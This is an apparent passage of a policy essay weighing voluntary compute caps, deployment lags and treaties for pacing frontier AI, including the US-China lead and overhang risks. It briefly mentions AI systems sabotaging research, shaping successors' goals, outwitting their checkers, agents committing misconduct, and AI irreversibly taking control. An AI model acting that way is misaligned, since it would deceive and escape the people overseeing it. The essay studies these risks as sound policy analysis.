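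In August, some members of the AI Futures Project thought that beginning aggressive pacing at once was clearly good in expectation, while others thought it neutral or weakly good. By 1 December the group had taken a firmer position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. The argument for starting now depends partly on that deal, because months gained at low capability are worth more if people use them to arrange a longer slowdown later.

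### Unused methods

If a lab delays only its large training runs, the better methods its staff find in the meantime pile up unused. Lifland calls this a software overhang. He fears that capabilities would jump suddenly when training resumes, and that competitors could steal the methods before then.

Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A lab that postponed a training run for a year could then use the same chips to match the result of a run three times as large. If it also had three times as many chips by then, it could match a run nine times as large as the original. Without the delay, the lab would have made the same gain in several steps, and people could have studied the models in between.

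AI Impacts sets out two extreme possibilities. Labs might catch up completely with where they would have been, in which case the delay gains no lasting time and makes later progress more abrupt. Or they might resume at their old rate, in which case every month of delay is a month gained. The actual outcome would be somewhere in between. Full catch-up is unlikely because labs learn from each large training run how to do the next, so they can't skip straight to a much bigger one, and because weaker models provide less of the revenue and research help that speed up progress. Still, how far labs would catch up is a guess, because no similar technology seems to have gone through a comparable pause.

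An overhang also matters only if labs can use it suddenly. They can apply the stored methods all at once if a limit expires on a set date or a court strikes it down, but only a few at a time if the limit rises gradually. Voluntary deals are especially vulnerable to a sudden end because any lab can drop its own restraint in a day.

Felipe Calero's essay *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* describes a "critical window", a range of capabilities in which AI is not yet very dangerous but is advanced enough to make preparation very useful. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens only delays the window by six months. If the labs are still using the overhang to make up lost ground when they reach the window, they pass through it faster than they would have without a pause. To be useful, a slowdown has to continue while the labs are in the window.

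Limiting research compute produces a smaller overhang than delaying final training runs, which Calero estimates use only about 10 percent of research compute. Under a 15 percent cap, a lab has far fewer chips both for finding new methods and for using them. Some overhang would remain because people can think of ideas without a computer, researchers can test many of them in small experiments, and chips continue to improve. Once the cap ended, a lab with a long list of promising ideas would have the chips to try them all.

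### Chips that can go back

If a lab abandons the deal, it can move some of its compute from serving customers back to research. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this kind of stored-up capacity "dry tinder" and raises it as an objection to a different plan from the same group.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines a treaty proposed by the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030 but keep building data centres. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the treaty collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 25 times faster than at the start of the pause, so one that would have lasted a year could take two weeks. By 2040 it would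 run about 600 times faster and could take less than a day.

Under the treaty, banned algorithms would also still be available in published papers, and many more companies and countries would own enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have a reason to strike first if it suspected another. Plan A would address this by giving each side the power to destroy the other's data centres, but Forethought doubts that a government would use that power, since it would lose its own in return.

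Much of this carries over to a voluntary compute shift on a smaller scale. If a cap made labs reach a given level of capability a year late, they would own about three times as many chips at that point as they would have without the deal. By the fivefold rule, three times the compute makes progress about 2.2 times faster. If the deal collapsed at the start of what would have been an 18-month takeoff, the takeoff would last about eight months. That is far longer than Forethought's two weeks, but the collapse would still undo most of the deal's benefit. The labs would have gained a year before the takeoff and lost 10 months during it, when time is probably worth more.

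The comparison assumes that the collapse is complete and sudden, and that a lab can immediately move chips from serving customers back to research. In its stock market filing, as Gan quotes it, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or customers. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that some leased equipment could prove poorly suited to its needs if those needs changed. Customer contracts would also slow the switch, though perhaps only by weeks.

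The danger from unused software is smaller than under the treaty, since capped labs would also do less research and wouldn't have to publish their capabilities findings. The AI Futures Project thinks this danger matters less for pacing within one country, because a domestic slowdown would be short anyway. That is fair for a one-year deal. If labs renewed it for three or four years while their compute tripled annually, the danger would start to resemble the one Forethought describes.

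For the treaty, Forethought leans towards limiting the number of chips and letting software advance slowly. Labs could do part of this by ordering fewer chips instead of finding other uses for them. That would leave fewer chips that could later fuel rapid AI progress, and according to the time-horizon model, the time gained would grow over the years. But it would also remove the main commercial attraction of a compute shift, which is that the chips keep earning money.

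### Caps, lags and layers

A deployment lag also slows research, by making labs do it with older models. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean also discuss a freeze, under which labs choose a capability level and use no model above it for AI research. Either rule can cover only the lab's internal use, or customers' use as well.

The effect of a lag depends on how fast models are improving. If models steadily became ten times better at research over an 18-month takeoff, a nine-month-old model would be about a third as good as the newest. In a nine-month takeoff, it would be a tenth as good. In the slower takeoff, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next one (a separate measure from its six-week training delay) would leave it using a model about 6 percent worse than the newest. A lag would have little effect today if models were contributing little to research, and a large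 effect in an intelligence explosion, when labs would most need to slow down. This is nearly the reverse of how a constant cap would work. In the August projections, progress was likewise faster under a nine-month lag than under the minimum compute shares at lower levels of capability, and slower at higher levels.

Lags also postpone the point at which an AI system could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would get new models before a lab's own researchers could use them, which would give outsiders more warning. People who doubt that AI can speed up its own development have little reason to object, since they would expect the rule to change very little.

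In a short post in November, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger argued for blocking the internal use of new models instead of moving compute. He was mostly thinking of a system in which a lab's permission to use a model depends on risk assessments. His proposal would therefore be stricter with models that looked dangerous, while a compute cap slows safe and unsafe research alike. But his version relies on somebody judging the risk correctly, whereas a cap needs only a count of chips and a rule for classifying jobs.

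Lifland and Dean's comparison, published partly in reply, slightly favours caps, but they think the difference is small enough that advocates should support whichever is clearly easier to achieve. Ideally they would combine the two, which would also address the objection about early and late time better than either rule alone. A lag has a practical advantage for a voluntary deal because Anthropic has already adopted a very short one, and rivals could match it without moving any chips.

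Calero would also combine several instruments, but all aimed at compute. Below the hard cap on research compute, the progressive tax would make each additional chip-hour more expensive than the last, so that companies drop their least valuable experiments first. A separate limit on the size of individual training runs would be a backstop in case a company evaded the other two. Calero treats unemployment as a different problem and would address it with a tax on deploying the most capable systems.

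Each layer makes up for weaknesses in the others. A cap gives certainty about the quantity of research but may damage the industry if regulators set it too low. A tax limits that damage and reduces some of the overhang, because companies will pay more to do research as it becomes more valuable. For the same reason, the tax restrains research less over time unless regulators raise it. Labs acting without a government can't tax one another, but they could copy the cap and the limit on training runs. They could perhaps imitate the tax by promising to donate more compute to outside safety researchers for every percentage point they add to their capabilities share.

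Calero's limits are also meant to change as people learn where the dangers are. They would tighten as AI approached a critical window and loosen once further preparation brought little benefit. A government could announce such a change for everyone at once. In a voluntary deal, each lab would have to decide for itself when to loosen its cap. Its rivals would see only that a larger share of its compute was going to capabilities, so they couldn't tell whether it was following the deal or breaking it.

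## Would the time survive outsiders, and would it be enough?

A compute cap slows only the labs that adopt it, so it can't delay the world's first system of a given capability past the date when the fastest lab outside the deal builds one. That could be an American lab that refused to join or a Chinese lab, which no American arrangement covers.

### An American holdout, or only China

Suppose every leading American lab adopts a 15 percent cap except one, which is three months behind and continues at full speed. With square-root returns to compute and total compute that triples every year, the cap delays the others by ten months in reaching a milestone that was 18 months away. The holdout passes them about six months into the deal and reaches the milestone only three months after the others would have without the cap. The capped labs probably wouldn't wait to be overtaken. To stay a month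 ahead, they would have to drop the cap after about four months, by which time it would have delayed the milestone by two months.

A three-month gap is realistic. scaling01 found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had followed basically the same trajectory on one popular index of AI performance. A voluntary deal therefore has to include every American lab near the frontier to gain more than a few months.

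Now suppose only Chinese labs stay outside the deal. In August the AI Futures Project estimated the raw American lead at four to eight months. The table assumes that each outsider's current lag stays the same, measured from where the leaders would have been if they hadn't slowed down.

| Fastest outsider | Delay in the world's first system |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| American lab, 3 months behind | 3 months |
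| Chinese lab, 4 months behind | 4 months |
| Chinese lab, 8 months behind | 8 months |
| Chinese lab, 12 months behind | 10 months |

In the last row the capped labs still arrive first, so the cap itself limits how much time the deal gains. Chinese competition is a fairly weak objection to a deal that gains less than a year, but a much stronger one to tightening the cap so that the delay grows to two or three years.

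### How far ahead are the American labs?

There are two ways to measure a lead in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders had what the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach what the leaders have now. The forward-looking gap matters more for a slowdown, but it is less certain because it is a forecast. When the leaders are pulling away, it is larger than the backward-looking gap.

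scaling01 estimated both after the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. Looking backward, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Looking forward, the fastest Chinese labs would need almost nine months from the April release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to match it, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the backward-looking gap was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four or more than 14.

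Later evidence suggests that the American lead has grown. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) asked in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* why American models had pulled ahead again. By early December, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model was in the top ten.

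Part of that change came from the test itself, because Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October to add real software engineering tasks, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the old version. Earlier that month, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3 percent, the smallest on record. 祁 thinks the new version may reveal a difference in ability that older benchmarks missed, which seems plausible because developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen.

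The size of the lead also depends on which skill is measured. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability, including whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Hacking is one of the main reasons people want to slow AI down, so the gap in hacking matters more here than the gap in making web pages, where Kimi K3 was ahead of every other model.

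All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. scaling01 suspects that they understate the American lead, because American labs were holding back their most capable models and test their models for safety more thoroughly. Six to 12 months seems a fair estimate of the gap going forward. If the gap is six months, Chinese labs would cut the ten-month delay to six, but if it is 12 months, they wouldn't affect the delay.

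### What happens to the lead when the leaders slow down?

Those figures apply when American labs are running at full speed. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone planning a slowdown needs to know how large the gap would be if the Americans slowed. Chinese labs have their own chips, researchers and data. They also benefit from American work through smuggled chips, espionage, staff who return from American companies, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. tilmanr and Schaeffer focus on distillation because its effect could be large and labs can do something to prevent it.

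The AI Futures Project put American labs' lead over China at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted. Catching up would take longer because Chinese labs would have no newer American models to distil and no new American methods to adopt or steal.

The two figures imply that Chinese labs working alone would move at a third to two-thirds of the American pace. Under the cap, the American labs would start at 48 percent of full speed and average about 63 percent on the way to the milestone. If these rates held, Chinese labs wouldn't catch up before the milestone, and all ten months would survive. Chinese labs would still get closer by distilling whatever the capped labs released, but copying alone can't take a lab past the one it copies. Even a lab that stole its rival's best model would only draw level, and would then have to continue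 with its own chips and people.

This is encouraging for a cap, but how encouraging depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which nobody outside the labs knows. scaling01 thinks distillation explains at least some of it. Followers also have an easier task because the leaders have already found what works. But Chinese labs make some gains on their own. Epoch AI notes that in a single year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that labs with so little compute try to keep up by using it more efficiently. They would keep those skills if the American labs slowed down.

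American developers also borrow from Chinese labs. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. If a Chinese lab moved ahead and published its model, American labs could learn from it too.

The deal's design can also affect copying. A cap that moves chips to customers gives them more access to existing models, including customers who want to distil them. The August plan to publish safety research has a similar drawback. The AI Futures Project would have every lab publish all its AI research under an international agreement, but thinks this is less desirable if the United States acts alone.

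### Can the United States afford it?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would endanger national security. Parrack concludes that the risk appears acceptable because America's main advantage is its compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lead worth several years, while its research lead is only a few months.

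More compute speeds up research because a lab can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, so the estimate agrees with the assumption behind the ten-month delay.

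Parrack's figures can also test the 15 percent cap. With 3.5 times the compute, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research using 29 percent of the compute it would otherwise use for research. If both labs devoted 66 percent of their compute to capabilities, the American lab would match the Chinese one at a cap of about 19 percent. At 15 percent, it would have a fifth less research compute than the Chinese lab. If the Chinese lab put almost all its compute into research, as Z.ai did in early 2025, the American lab would need a cap of about 27 percent to match it.

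So the compute argument by itself supports a somewhat looser cap than Larsen and Dean's. A lab could still choose 15 percent if it was willing to use up some of its lead. Parrack thinks the country could use up some of its lead to improve safety and security. It could later return to twice China's research compute and extend the lead again.

The compute not spent on research would be useful too. If China put half its compute into research and a single American effort matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. If four American labs each matched China's entire research compute, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

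Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't, which could make a ratio between national totals misleading. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's ability to concentrate enough chips in one lab to match the Americans matters more. When leading American training runs used about 100,000 GPUs, China had enough to match them despite its smaller total. CSIS expects matching them to get harder, since training a single frontier model could take millions of GPUs by 2030.

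America's nine-to-one advantage over China in AI compute wouldn't protect a capped lab from a Chinese government determined to pool all of its country's compute. Suppose the largest American lab owns a quarter of the country's AI compute, or 2.25 times China's total. If it could use only 15 percent of that for capabilities research, the research would use about a third as much compute as China has. A pooled Chinese project that served no customers could then use about three times as much for research and, by the square-root rule, work about 1.7 times as fast. China would have to give up its commercial AI services, though, and the American labs could respond by lifting the cap.

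Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. If a Chinese lab doubled its compute by buying or smuggling more chips, the American lab's advantage would fall to 1.75 times, and the cap needed to stay level would rise from 19 to 38 percent. American Action Forum lists several bills meant to preserve the American advantage, including the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Amodei and Mowshowitz both support these three. Supporters of a voluntary slowdown therefore have a practical reason to care about trade policy, which the labs don't control.

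The United States might also lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that the country can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. This requires someone to notice in time, which will be harder if Chinese labs stop publishing their best models. In a voluntary deal, each lab would also have to judge for itself whether that point had come, and its rivals might mistake a sincere fear of China for an excuse to race.

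### Does slowing down concede the race?

According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers believe that whoever first builds something like human-level AI will use it to gain a lasting strategic advantage. If they are right, giving up any part of a lead looks reckless.

In a contest with one winner, finishing first matters more than the margin. A country that was certain of an eight-month lead could spend four months of it on safety and still win. But recent estimates of the lead range from a few weeks to more than a year, depending on the test, and a policymaker who thinks second place means permanent defeat will plan for the smallest estimate.

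In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States would still control it. This is a good question for anyone who worries about losing the race but not about losing control of the technology, though Amodei worries about both.

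China may also be less focused on catching up quickly than the race view implies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's plan, known as "fast follow", to catch up in chip production over the long term. China is most likely to dominate in applications, since it already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure. If so, moving compute from research to customers might even help the United States by putting more American AI to use where the competition is strongest.

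### What could people do with the time?

The proposals' effect is easiest to calculate for safety research. Under the proportional rule in Larsen and Dean's example, a 15 percent cap would nearly triple a company's compute for non-capabilities research. If the company's total compute tripled every year, this research would receive eight to nine times as much compute before the milestone as it would without the cap. The larger share accounts for a factor of about three, and the extra ten months account for another three because they come when the company has the most chips. If a holdout reached the milestone first, three months later than it would have been reached without the cap, the increase would be only about fourfold.

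Eight times the compute won't produce eight times the knowledge. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, so he puts much of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research. He argues that how much time those systems have still matters. Labs could also use the compute to more closely monitor the models they already run.

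Security may be the most urgent use of the time, because a lead is of little use if a foreign government can steal it. Citing a 2024 RAND study, Parrack writes that frontier labs aren't on track to withstand attacks by a state and would probably need help. The AI Futures Project thinks a country that slowed research while improving security as fast as possible might have a larger lead when AI became superhuman than one that raced. Parrack adds that a steady pace might not slow labs much overall. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. Careful work would prevent only some of those losses, so pacing would probably still slow labs, but by less than it first appears.

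A year could also be long enough to pass laws. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require labs to pace now with almost no preparation, but would do it better and more efficiently after some practice. It recommends trying out a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 percent, choosing outside auditors in advance and deciding what access they need. Labs could begin some of this work voluntarily. Legislation is less predictable and could easily take longer than a year.

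Talks with China would probably take longest, because two governments that distrust each other would have to agree on limits and on who checks them. The AI Futures Project hopes China might follow an American slowdown voluntarily, since China also wants AI development to be safe. If it didn't, American experience with audits could still help set up a treaty later.

Supporters of a deal disagree about how to get one. Anthropic argues that engagement on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States first defends its compute advantage. Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China to obtain a mutual agreement. The two positions are compatible only if the United States is willing to bargain away some of its advantage.

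### Would a year be enough?

The AI Futures Project doesn't think the time would be enough. Lifland writes that the world would need many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, to make the risk very small. The group doesn't believe people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI's help.

In an illustrative example from the group's August paper, a full-speed takeoff of 18 months carries a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take control. Strict limits on each company's risk could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, 40 percent works out at roughly 1 percent per company per month, which the group calls enormously high. In the example a government enforces the limits, so a voluntary cap might well achieve less.

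Lifland's modelling also suggests that the steps taken so far would gain little time. In his model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Even a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by only about two months.

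Larsen and Dean therefore want the year to lead to an international agreement, and name two candidates.

- **Plan A** is the AI Futures Project's proposed treaty between the United States and China. Besides pausing software progress, the two countries would refit chips so that they could run models but not train them, and make AI research public. Development could resume later under safety rules.
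- **Plan S** comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. It would keep these limits until people could continue safely, while existing AI applications stayed in use.

Lifland favours an immediate pause partly because it would show China that the United States was serious about negotiating one of these plans. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it, and look for ways to slow China down. A voluntary compute cap is a much weaker first step than the pause he wants, but labs could take it before any government agreed.

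Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. He writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He supports strict export controls and talks with China, but doesn't make the safety of the whole project depend on them. Lifland infers from this that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be enough.

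Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he doubts that careful work and moderate caution would be enough for a superintelligence. Success with weaker models can't settle the matter, because it is only limited evidence about models that could outwit the people checking them.

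Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, gives the fullest account of the possible downsides of restraint. He also argues that humanity could lose everything if people need more time to make the next generation of AI safe and don't take it. In his view, anyone who admits that such situations are realistic and still opposes significant restraint is in effect saying that, if one arises, "our plan is to die". He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development a good deal, and would at least make sure that it could.

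Restraint can also do harm. A slowdown might cede ground to authoritarian governments, delay the benefits of safe AI, or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith especially worries that an international regime might concentrate power by putting AI development in a few hands. Restraint also gets harder to maintain as algorithms improve, because any chips outside the agreement become more dangerous. Carlsmith still concludes that people should try hard to develop the ability to slow down.

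A voluntary compute cap avoids some of these drawbacks. It creates no central authority, and labs can end it quickly if it goes wrong. But it does little to stop outsiders from catching up, and it might not last long enough to matter.

Other people doubt that the danger justifies any delay. David Sacks expects AI to improve its successors only gradually, and anyone who expects that has little reason to give up a year of progress to prevent an intelligence explosion. Leicht takes the danger seriously but objects to a complete halt. Both might find a conditional plan like IFP's easier to accept than a cap starting in January 2027.

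### The facts in dispute

Most of these disagreements are about facts more than values. Nearly everyone involved would accept a year's delay to prevent a likely catastrophe, but few would do so to prevent a remote one. The largest disagreement is over how hard it is to align a system smarter than its makers. If a year or two of well-funded research would probably solve the problem, Amodei's plan could work without a treaty, but if it would take ten years, no American slowdown could last long enough.

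They also disagree about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. If the speedup is gradual, people can correct mistakes as they find them, and a ten-month delay helps modestly. If it is very fast, a lead of a few months could decide who controls the technology, so both the delay and the risk of being overtaken matter much more. Evidence on this arrives every month, since labs can measure how much their own models contribute to research, but it would be more persuasive if the labs published it.

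Nobody knows whether China would join, follow or race, and the Chinese government may not have decided. It is easier to find out how much Chinese labs depend on American models. If American labs held back for six months, outsiders could see whether Chinese releases improved more slowly. A marked slowdown would suggest that copying had driven much of China's progress, and that the United States had more time than its raw lead suggested. If Chinese labs kept improving at the same rate, American labs would have lost several months of their lead and learned that they couldn't safely give up many more.
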